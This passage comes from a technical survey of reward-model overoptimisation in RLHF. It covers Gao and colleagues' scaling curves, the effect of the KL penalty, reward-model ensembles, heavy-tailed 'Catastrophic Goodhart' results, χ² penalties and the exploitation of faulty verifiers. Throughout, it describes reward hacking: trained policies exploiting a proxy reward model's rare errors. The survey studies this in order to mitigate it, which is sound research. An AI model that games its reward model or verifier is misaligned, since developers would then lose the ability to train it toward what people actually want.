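and the gain there is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, d is 10.3 and the divergence is about 106 nats. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| Divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
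|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.07 |
| 53 | 2.95 |
| 106 | 3.09 |
| 213 | 2.86 |
| 400 | 2.03 |
| 786 | 0 |

Two thirds of the available gain comes in the first 10 nats. The peak is also quite flat: for any a and b, a policy at half the peak's divergence gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the peak's divergence gets 92%. A developer therefore doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak, but does have to know roughly where it is. That's hard because its location is very sensitive to b. With a still at 1, the peak is at 41 nats if b is 0.35 and at 403 nats if b is 0.25.

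The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to errors that appear as the policy leaves the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. They look to such errors because random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian with the same variance, selecting for a high proxy reward selects partly for noise, so each extra point of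 proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never turns down.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Lambert puts the difference at about a factor of ten. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of divergence. A budget in nats that suits best-of-n therefore doesn't indicate the right budget for PPO.

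### What the penalty changed

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Larger penalties made the divergence level off, and the gold reward settled earlier. But the penalty did not change the gold reward at any given divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping an unpenalised run early.

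At the same divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. A penalty on divergence would plausibly push training to get more proxy reward per nat. In these runs, the extra proxy reward came with no measurable gain in gold reward, so the team left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

The researchers also warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and said they had seen some evidence of that. They used mostly default PPO settings. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

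### Is the penalty only early stopping?

It is tempting to conclude that a developer could drop the penalty and simply stop training sooner. That argument needs four premises:

1. At a given divergence, the true reward is the same whatever the penalty.
2. Without a penalty, the divergence rises steadily, so the run passes through every value at which the developer might want to stop.
3. The developer can tell when to stop.
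4. Two policies with the same divergence and the same true reward are interchangeable.

The premise that true reward at a given divergence is the same whatever the penalty comes from one policy size, one reward-model size and one algorithm. Lambert writes in his chapter that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, but he offers no experiment to support this.

A newer sweep of β also leaves open whether β changes the quality reached at a given divergence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy and trains on a judge's preferences between them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as the gold standard, and smaller Qwen3 models served as the judges. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose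 from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, a scale computed from pairwise comparisons. The weaker constraints mostly let the policy move further from the reference while its quality was still improving. Isolating any other effect of β would require comparing runs at equal divergence, and the surviving divergence records are too heavily smoothed for that.

There is better evidence against the broader claim that divergence alone determines the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares ordinary KL penalties of several sizes with a method that keeps the policy to responses for which the reward model has enough training data to be reliable. With that method, the gold reward kept rising past the divergences at which it had begun to fall under the KL penalties. Reference resets can also improve the true reward reached at a given divergence.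 These results show that the true reward depends on how the policy differs from the reference as well as how far, but not that a larger coefficient on the ordinary penalty improves the true reward at a given divergence.

Divergence rose roughly steadily in Gao and colleagues' runs, but in the ordinary RLHF runs in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), it overshot and then fell back as training converged. A rule that stops at a target divergence could therefore stop such a run too early. Divergence probably fell back because those runs were optimising a penalised reward. The assumption of a steady rise may therefore be sound for unpenalised runs, but stopping a penalised run at 10 nats is not the same as letting it converge there.

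Knowing when to stop is harder, because a developer can measure the divergence but not the true reward, and the right divergence varies a great deal between reward models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. If that divergence is an average per token, as is common in GRPO code, a 500-token answer had moved by less than 4 nats, and a stopping rule set at 10 nats would not have triggered during the decline. Choosing β requires the same knowledge of how much divergence is right, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer the penalty.

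The claim that such policies are interchangeable is the weakest of the four. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but points out that if penalised policies get more proxy reward, they must be different policies and may generalise differently. Average gold reward can't show this difference, because two policies can have the same average even if one is slightly worse on every prompt and the other is fine on most prompts but very bad on a few.

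The best direct evidence indicates that the KL penalty doesn't raise peak true quality, at least with PPO at ordinary settings, which is a good reason not to rely on it to repair a poor reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a smaller KL budget still leaves the policy maximising the wrong proxy. Removing the penalty isn't necessarily harmless, though, because the developer then needs another way to decide when to stop training.

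### What moves the peak

With a larger reward model, gold reward peaks at a larger divergence and reaches a higher value. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Since the peak is at $e^{a/b-1}$, a modest fall in $b$ moves it to a much larger divergence, so the best β can differ between large and small reward models. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

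More preference data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. The team could not find a simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and prove that M comparisons and a budget of Δ nats allow a gain of at most

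$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\Delta,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with Δ is the Gaussian limit from before. The other part reflects how little the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best a policy can do is pick the best of those. On this account the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by just 37%.

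To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. The square root of log M fitted the results well, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The data do rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root.

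The curve mixes the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training, because the team added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, and trained in batches of 600. The smallest dataset therefore had two prompts and gave the reward model a single update. The team also trained no policies, testing only best-of-n and a reweighting of the reference's responses. Divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning, so the 2.3-nat figure shouldn't be carried over to PPO.

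Ensembles of reward models are another way to move the peak. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

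Suppose four of the five models give a bizarre response a score of 0 and the fifth wrongly gives it 5, while all five give an ordinary response 0.8. The bizarre response has a mean of 1, so it wins when scores are averaged. Its lowest score is 0, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is −1, so the ordinary response wins under either of those rules. None of the three rules helps if all five models make the same mistake.

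The team used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimisation under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules, though the mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. With PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 then did, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 0.2, which cost a good deal of gold reward. This is one of the better arguments for keeping a small penalty, since it did useful work alongside a more cautious reward. (The team measured PPO's divergence with k2, which is biased far from the reference, so their figures in nats aren't comparable with other papers'.)

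Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses one reward model with three output layers, and reports gold rewards similar to those of a full ensemble of three. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why ensembles help, and show that the harm from errors in the proxy can grow exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks.

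A developer can also retrain the reward model as the policy moves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, collecting new gold labels on the latest policy's responses in each. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from training each new reward model on the pooled data from every round and restarting the policy from the supervised model. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little over using the newest one, at least with small reward models. Gains shrank after the third round.

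### Whether the curves hold for current models

True quality has also risen and then fallen in newer models and with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

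In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, larger judges again gave better results, even when the judge was bigger than the policy it trained. Gao and colleagues had suggested, on weak evidence, that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and data. This fits less well with what Raychev and colleagues found when they compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model also answered directly, which may have favoured the direct judges, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set looks like a poor guide to how much optimisation a reward model can withstand.

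Raychev and colleagues also found that larger policies peaked earlier under the reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the smaller ones were near their best at the end of the run, around step 460. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly moved the peak, but they measured its position in nats of divergence rather than training steps. Both results would follow if a larger policy covers the same divergence in fewer steps.

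The formulas have been tested much less than the general shape. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies, and Raychev and colleagues chose not to fit a law in KL because their records were smoothed. *RePO* (2025) reports that $d(a - b\log d)$ fits well when $d$ is the margin by which a policy favours preferred responses, rather than a divergence, and GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold reward. A formula with two free constants can evidently fit many curves that rise and then fall, so a good fit is only weak evidence that √KL is the right scale.

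An imperfect proxy does not always produce such a curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is still correct, so optimising the proxy does no harm. Depending on where the errors lie, the true reward can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

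Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once policies became capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which they thought their own models could not do. The largest policies in the story-writing and rubric experiments have 8 billion parameters, so these replications provide little evidence about whether the curves hold for the most capable models.

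## What a small divergence guarantees when the reward model is wrong

The usual case for the KL penalty is an argument in three steps:

1. The reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses, because it learned from text like that.
2. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference.
3. The reward model is therefore accurate on the trained policy's responses too.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the argument in almost these terms. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first two steps are about averages. A reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a few rare responses, and a policy with a small average divergence can still write those responses a thousand times as often as the reference does. To be valid, the argument needs either an assumption about the errors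 on rare responses or a divergence that penalises large probability ratios more heavily.

### How far the average error can move

Write V for the true reward and ξ for the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is V + ξ, and suppose that ξ averages zero over the reference's responses. Training can raise this average by favouring responses that the reward model overrates. The proof of the formula for the optimal policy works for any function in the reward's place, so it also limits the error. For every policy and every λ above zero,

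$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\xi] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda \xi}\big]\Big)$$

If the errors all lie within a range of width R, the second term in the brackets is at most λ²R²/8. Choosing the best λ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\xi] \le R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

With R = 1, the average error can rise by at most 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, and from there on the bound guarantees nothing, because errors within a range of 1 can't rise by more than 1 anyway. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats, where the bound doesn't help.

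If the errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the same calculation gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This is the limit that Mroueh proved for reward gains, applied to the error instead. It turns a measured proxy gain into a guarantee about the true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{proxy gain} - \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 10 nats, the deduction is 2.24. A proxy gain of 3 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.76, but a proxy gain of 2 does not guarantee any true gain.

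For an ideal optimiser with Gaussian proxy rewards of standard deviation s, the proxy gain is $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the true reward rises at every divergence as long as σ is smaller than s. This is about the strongest guarantee the usual argument gives, but it assumes that σ describes the errors far out in the tail. A test set of a few thousand responses is too small to measure the errors on the one-in-3.5-million responses that a policy at 12.5 nats typically writes in the Gaussian case.

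### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, as it does for power laws. For heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{\lambda\xi}$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$, so the bound above is infinite too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this isn't just a weakness of the bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

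Suppose the reference writes some response once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates it by 100,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand tries, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an average proxy reward about 100 points higher. Its divergence is

$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.006 \text{ nats}$$

The policy's answers are the same as the reference's 99.9% of the time, so the true reward has hardly changed.

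Theorem 1 in the paper makes this general. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then some distribution has an average reward above any chosen number and a divergence below any chosen number. To prove it, pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. These rewards are all at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence this adds is at most about

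$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(t)}$$

where P(t) is the reference's probability of a reward above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. If P(t) is t⁻³ and c is 10, the policy's divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. For an exponential tail the expression levels off instead, and for a Gaussian tail it grows.

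Theorem 2 covers light tails, where the average of $e^{\lambda\xi}$ under the reference policy is finite for some λ > 0. A limit on the divergence then limits the average of ξ under the fine-tuned policy, and that average approaches its value under the reference policy as the divergence goes to zero.

Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result from distributions of reward to language models. A policy can produce the required distribution over whole responses even though it chooses tokens one at a time, because each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. Raising the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor gives a distribution over texts, and that distribution's next-token probabilities define the policy.

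Together, these results show that if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their true reward is no higher than the reference's in the limit, which is the catastrophe the title refers to. The penalised objective also has no maximum in this case, because $Z(x)$ is infinite at every β.

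By Theorem 4, if the error ξ and the true reward V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The optimal policy reweights each response by $e^{(V+\xi)/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{\xi/\beta}$. Because V and ξ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. If both exponentials have finite averages, the true reward therefore rises exactly as if the developer had optimised it directly with the same β, although the errors use up some of the divergence.

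The difference between heavy and light tails also appears without a KL constraint. Kwa and colleagues get much the same results, under slightly stronger conditions, for a process that only selects responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter one called Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for the Llama responses, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

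Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. In the one-in-a-million example, by contrast, a tiny divergence gained 100 points.

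These tests are reassuring, but they measured the tail of the reward, while the theorems depend on the tail of the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. The search was also far from exhaustive. Any model with a limited context has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but heavy tails are still a concern if the rewards follow that pattern out to very large values.

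Even with heavy tails, only some policies with high proxy reward are catastrophic, and training may never find one. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both keep growing, and the true reward may grow too. They worry more about a developer who caps the divergence or keeps adjusting β to reach a target divergence, because any divergence used to improve answers is then unavailable for exploiting the reward model's rare, enormous errors, which raises the proxy reward far more.

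A bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but it has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as profits from share trading are. Capping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses.

### When errors depend on quality

The gold-reward experiments repeatedly found overoptimisation, although Theorem 4 seems to imply that it shouldn't happen if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the theorem's assumption of independence. Training that favours outputs with large errors may also favour features that people dislike.

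The paper gives an example in which the true reward stops growing as the proxy reward rises, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The highest proxy rewards go almost entirely to these mediocre responses when they have large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher proxy rewards brings the average true reward to a finite limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but the correct value is 1, because the better of the mediocre responses need a slightly smaller error to reach the same proxy reward.

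El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They show that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the true reward and work through two cases.

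In the first case, the true reward and the error are jointly Gaussian, with any correlation between them. When the proxy reward is very high, each further point of it brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,\,V+\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(V+\xi)}$$

points of true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which guarantees that this is positive. In fact a positive correlation between proxy and true reward is enough. They call this outcome benign, because the true reward keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy vanishes among the highest-scoring responses. The exponential reweighting in the optimal policy gives the same ratio. However, the result needs the Gaussian relationship to hold arbitrarily far into the tail, which is what the usual argument was supposed to establish.

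In the second case, the true reward has a minimum of zero and an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest on the worst responses. The average true reward then falls towards zero as the proxy reward rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, as long as the tail is still heavy. For one setting of the model, responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.01. With a thinner tail, that average is about 0.000001. A thinner tail makes large errors rarer, but a response with a large error is even more likely to be bad. A developer therefore can't judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone.

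### Coverage and the χ² penalty

Coverage is how well the reference's responses represent those that another policy would write. Researchers usually measure it by the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference's. In the one-in-a-million example, this ratio reaches 1,000 at a divergence of only 0.006 nats, so a small KL divergence doesn't ensure good coverage.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make coverage an explicit, separate assumption: for every policy within a KL budget, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is at most some constant C on every response. The policy's shortfall in the penalised objective is then at most C times the root-mean-square error of the reward the policy implies, measured on pairs of responses from the reference. This assumption makes the usual argument valid, but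 C can be enormous. If the reference gives a long answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a policy within 1 nat can still write that answer 0.4% of the time, so C has to be more than 10⁹⁷.

Huang and colleagues replace the penalty instead. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

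A short calculation, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits the error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\xi|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\xi|\Big] \le \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\xi^2\big]}$$

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee for the difference in reward between two responses. Their only assumption about the tails of the error is that its mean square is finite on the reference policy's responses. Training a reward model reduces a quantity close to this mean squared error.

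In the one-in-a-million example, the policy's χ² divergence is about 1, although its KL divergence is only 0.006. The root-mean-square error under the reference is 100, so the inequality allows the policy an average error of up to 141. Its actual average error is 100. The first step of the usual argument therefore fails in this example if "accurate" means a small mean squared error. A developer would probably not notice the problem, because a test on 10,000 of the reference's responses has only a 1% chance of including the bad one.

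The two penalties also have very different optimal policies. If rewards lie within a range of width R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding a χ² penalty reduces this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone and about 11 with the χ² penalty added.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why this matters. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 comparisons of the reference's responses, and that four kinds of response are possible:

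| Response | Probability under the reference | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 1/2,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrible | 1/2,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | the rest | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons. The data then can't show which of the two is excellent, and the reward model may swap them, as it does in this example. At β = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy gives the terrible response 96% of the time and has a true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. If we add a χ² penalty of the same weight, the optimal policy gives the terrible response 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99% of the time, and its true reward is 0.50.

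A larger β would also have fixed the KL policy. At β = 0.15, it gives the safe response 94% of the time, for a true reward of 0.47. The KL penalty can therefore work here, but setting β too small does much more damage than it does with the χ² penalty. Huang and colleagues show that this difference grows with the amount of data. With n comparisons, the KL policy avoids the terrible response only if β shrinks no faster than 1/log n, whereas with the χ² penalty β can shrink as fast as 1/√n.

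They also prove a guarantee for their algorithm, χPO. For any competing policy, with β chosen to suit it, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

times a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C is 1 plus the competitor's χ² divergence from the reference. Only the competitor's coverage matters. Guarantees for ordinary KL-regularised methods depend on the worst coverage among all the candidate policies. The reference has a C of 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the reference. It has no special ability to find rare excellent responses, though. For a competitor that always gives a one-in-a-million response, C is a million.

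The χ² guarantee also weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. For the Gaussian reweighting, χ² is $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so at 10 nats the inequality multiplies the root-mean-square error by 22,000. Neither penalty gives a useful general guarantee at the divergences RLHF runs often reach.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). It proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the proxy reward finite for a class of reward tails, including some heavy ones for which a KL budget can fail to do so. In the one-in-a-million example, log(1 + χ²) is 0.69 nats, more than a hundred times the KL divergence.

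### Why other theory favours KL

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty also reduces the number of labels needed. It proves that the number needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε once ε is small, whereas earlier analyses had 1/ε². At that rate, cutting the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many labels instead of a hundred times.

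The improvement follows from the earlier result that a policy's shortfall in the penalised objective is β KL(π ‖ π*). If the policy is optimal for a learned reward that differs slightly from the true one, this comes to about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{2\beta}$$

With the penalty, the shortfall falls in proportion to 1/n, as the variance of the error does. Without a penalty, a small error can make the policy switch completely from one response to another, so the shortfall can be as large as the error, which falls only as 1/√n.

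This result also assumes coverage. Zhao and colleagues require that, for any two candidate reward functions, the squared disagreement on any one response be at most D² times the average squared disagreement on the reference's responses. A small D² therefore rules out isolated errors, since D² must be at least a million if two candidates differ only on a response that the reference produces one time in a million. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε), so D² sets a minimum but doesn't multiply the 1/(βε) term.

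Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, go further and show that a developer can use the best current estimate of the reward without adjusting it for uncertainty. Most earlier algorithms with such guarantees made that adjustment. The proof relies on bounds on the ratio of the KL-optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$.

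Huang and colleagues use the same upper limit to argue that KL is too weak. The two views are compatible because they concern different values of β. At β = 1 the ratio is at most 2.7, and the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model has data. At β = 0.1 the limit rises to 22,000, and Wu and colleagues' guarantee for learning during training contains the same factor.

They also measure success differently. Zhao, Wu and their colleagues use the penalised objective, which counts divergence against the policy, while Huang and colleagues use the true reward alone. To get within ε of a competitor's true reward using the penalised objective, β times the competitor's divergence must be at most about ε. So β must shrink in proportion to ε, which makes 1/(βε) proportional to 1/ε² again. The reduction in labels therefore applies only when a developer wants to stay near the reference for its own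 sake, not just as a means to a higher true reward.

All these results except the one on tails assume that the true reward is among the candidates, so that enough labels would identify it. More labels can't correct an error that the raters share, or one caused by the reward model's form. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) relaxes the assumption and proves bounds that worsen as the best candidate's error grows. It still assumes that this error is bounded on every response and that the noise is light-tailed, and it leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

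### Measuring outcomes instead of actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a weaker idea of accuracy. They ask only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over the situations and actions that occur under the reference. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

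If ρ is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a χ² divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. This suggests penalizing √χ² with a coefficient equal to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty. The guarantee covers only a small region. For the Gaussian reweighting with ρ = 0.8, the bound no longer guarantees any true gain beyond about 0.9 nats.

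The χ² in this formula compares the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. RLHF instead compares the policies' actions in each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for single responses to prompts, because the policy's actions don't affect which prompt comes next. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted nearly the same as the reference but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

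The team compared penalties in several simulated tasks and in RLHF, with a larger reward model as the true reward. These are median true rewards over five runs (higher is better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands):

| | Glucose control | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
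| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| χ² on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 16.94 |

Every penalty was far better than none. Measuring divergence in occupancy rather than actions mattered most for glucose control, where the penalty on actions left the policy no better than the reference. In RLHF, the gap between KL and χ² was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The table shows each penalty at its best coefficient, and identifying that coefficient required the true reward.

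Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is relevant to language models that use tools or hold long conversations. For a task of limited length, the total KL divergence over all the steps limits how far outcomes can move from those of the reference policy, because the environment responds to both policies in the same way. The average KL divergence per step doesn't set such a limit, because it doesn't account for the length of the task.

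### When the reference can't be trusted

A small divergence from a bad reference is no protection. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the reference is the prior, so its faults carry over to the posterior unless the reward corrects them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies faulty mechanical checks, notes that a small KL divergence keeps the probability of exploiting the check low only if that probability is also low under the reference. The highest probability that a policy can give to a bad behaviour depends on both:

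| KL budget (nats) | Reference does it once in a million tries | Reference does it once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 76% | 100% |

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a reference that imperfectly imitates a trusted source, such as careful human writers. Training the reference keeps KL(trusted ‖ reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ reference) small. Keeping both small doesn't limit KL(policy ‖ trusted). Suppose the trusted source never gives a certain answer, but the reference gives it 1% of the time because its training data can't rule it out. KL(trusted ‖ reference) is then 0.01 nats. If the policy gives the answer 10% of the time, KL(policy ‖ reference) is only 0.14 nats, but KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite.

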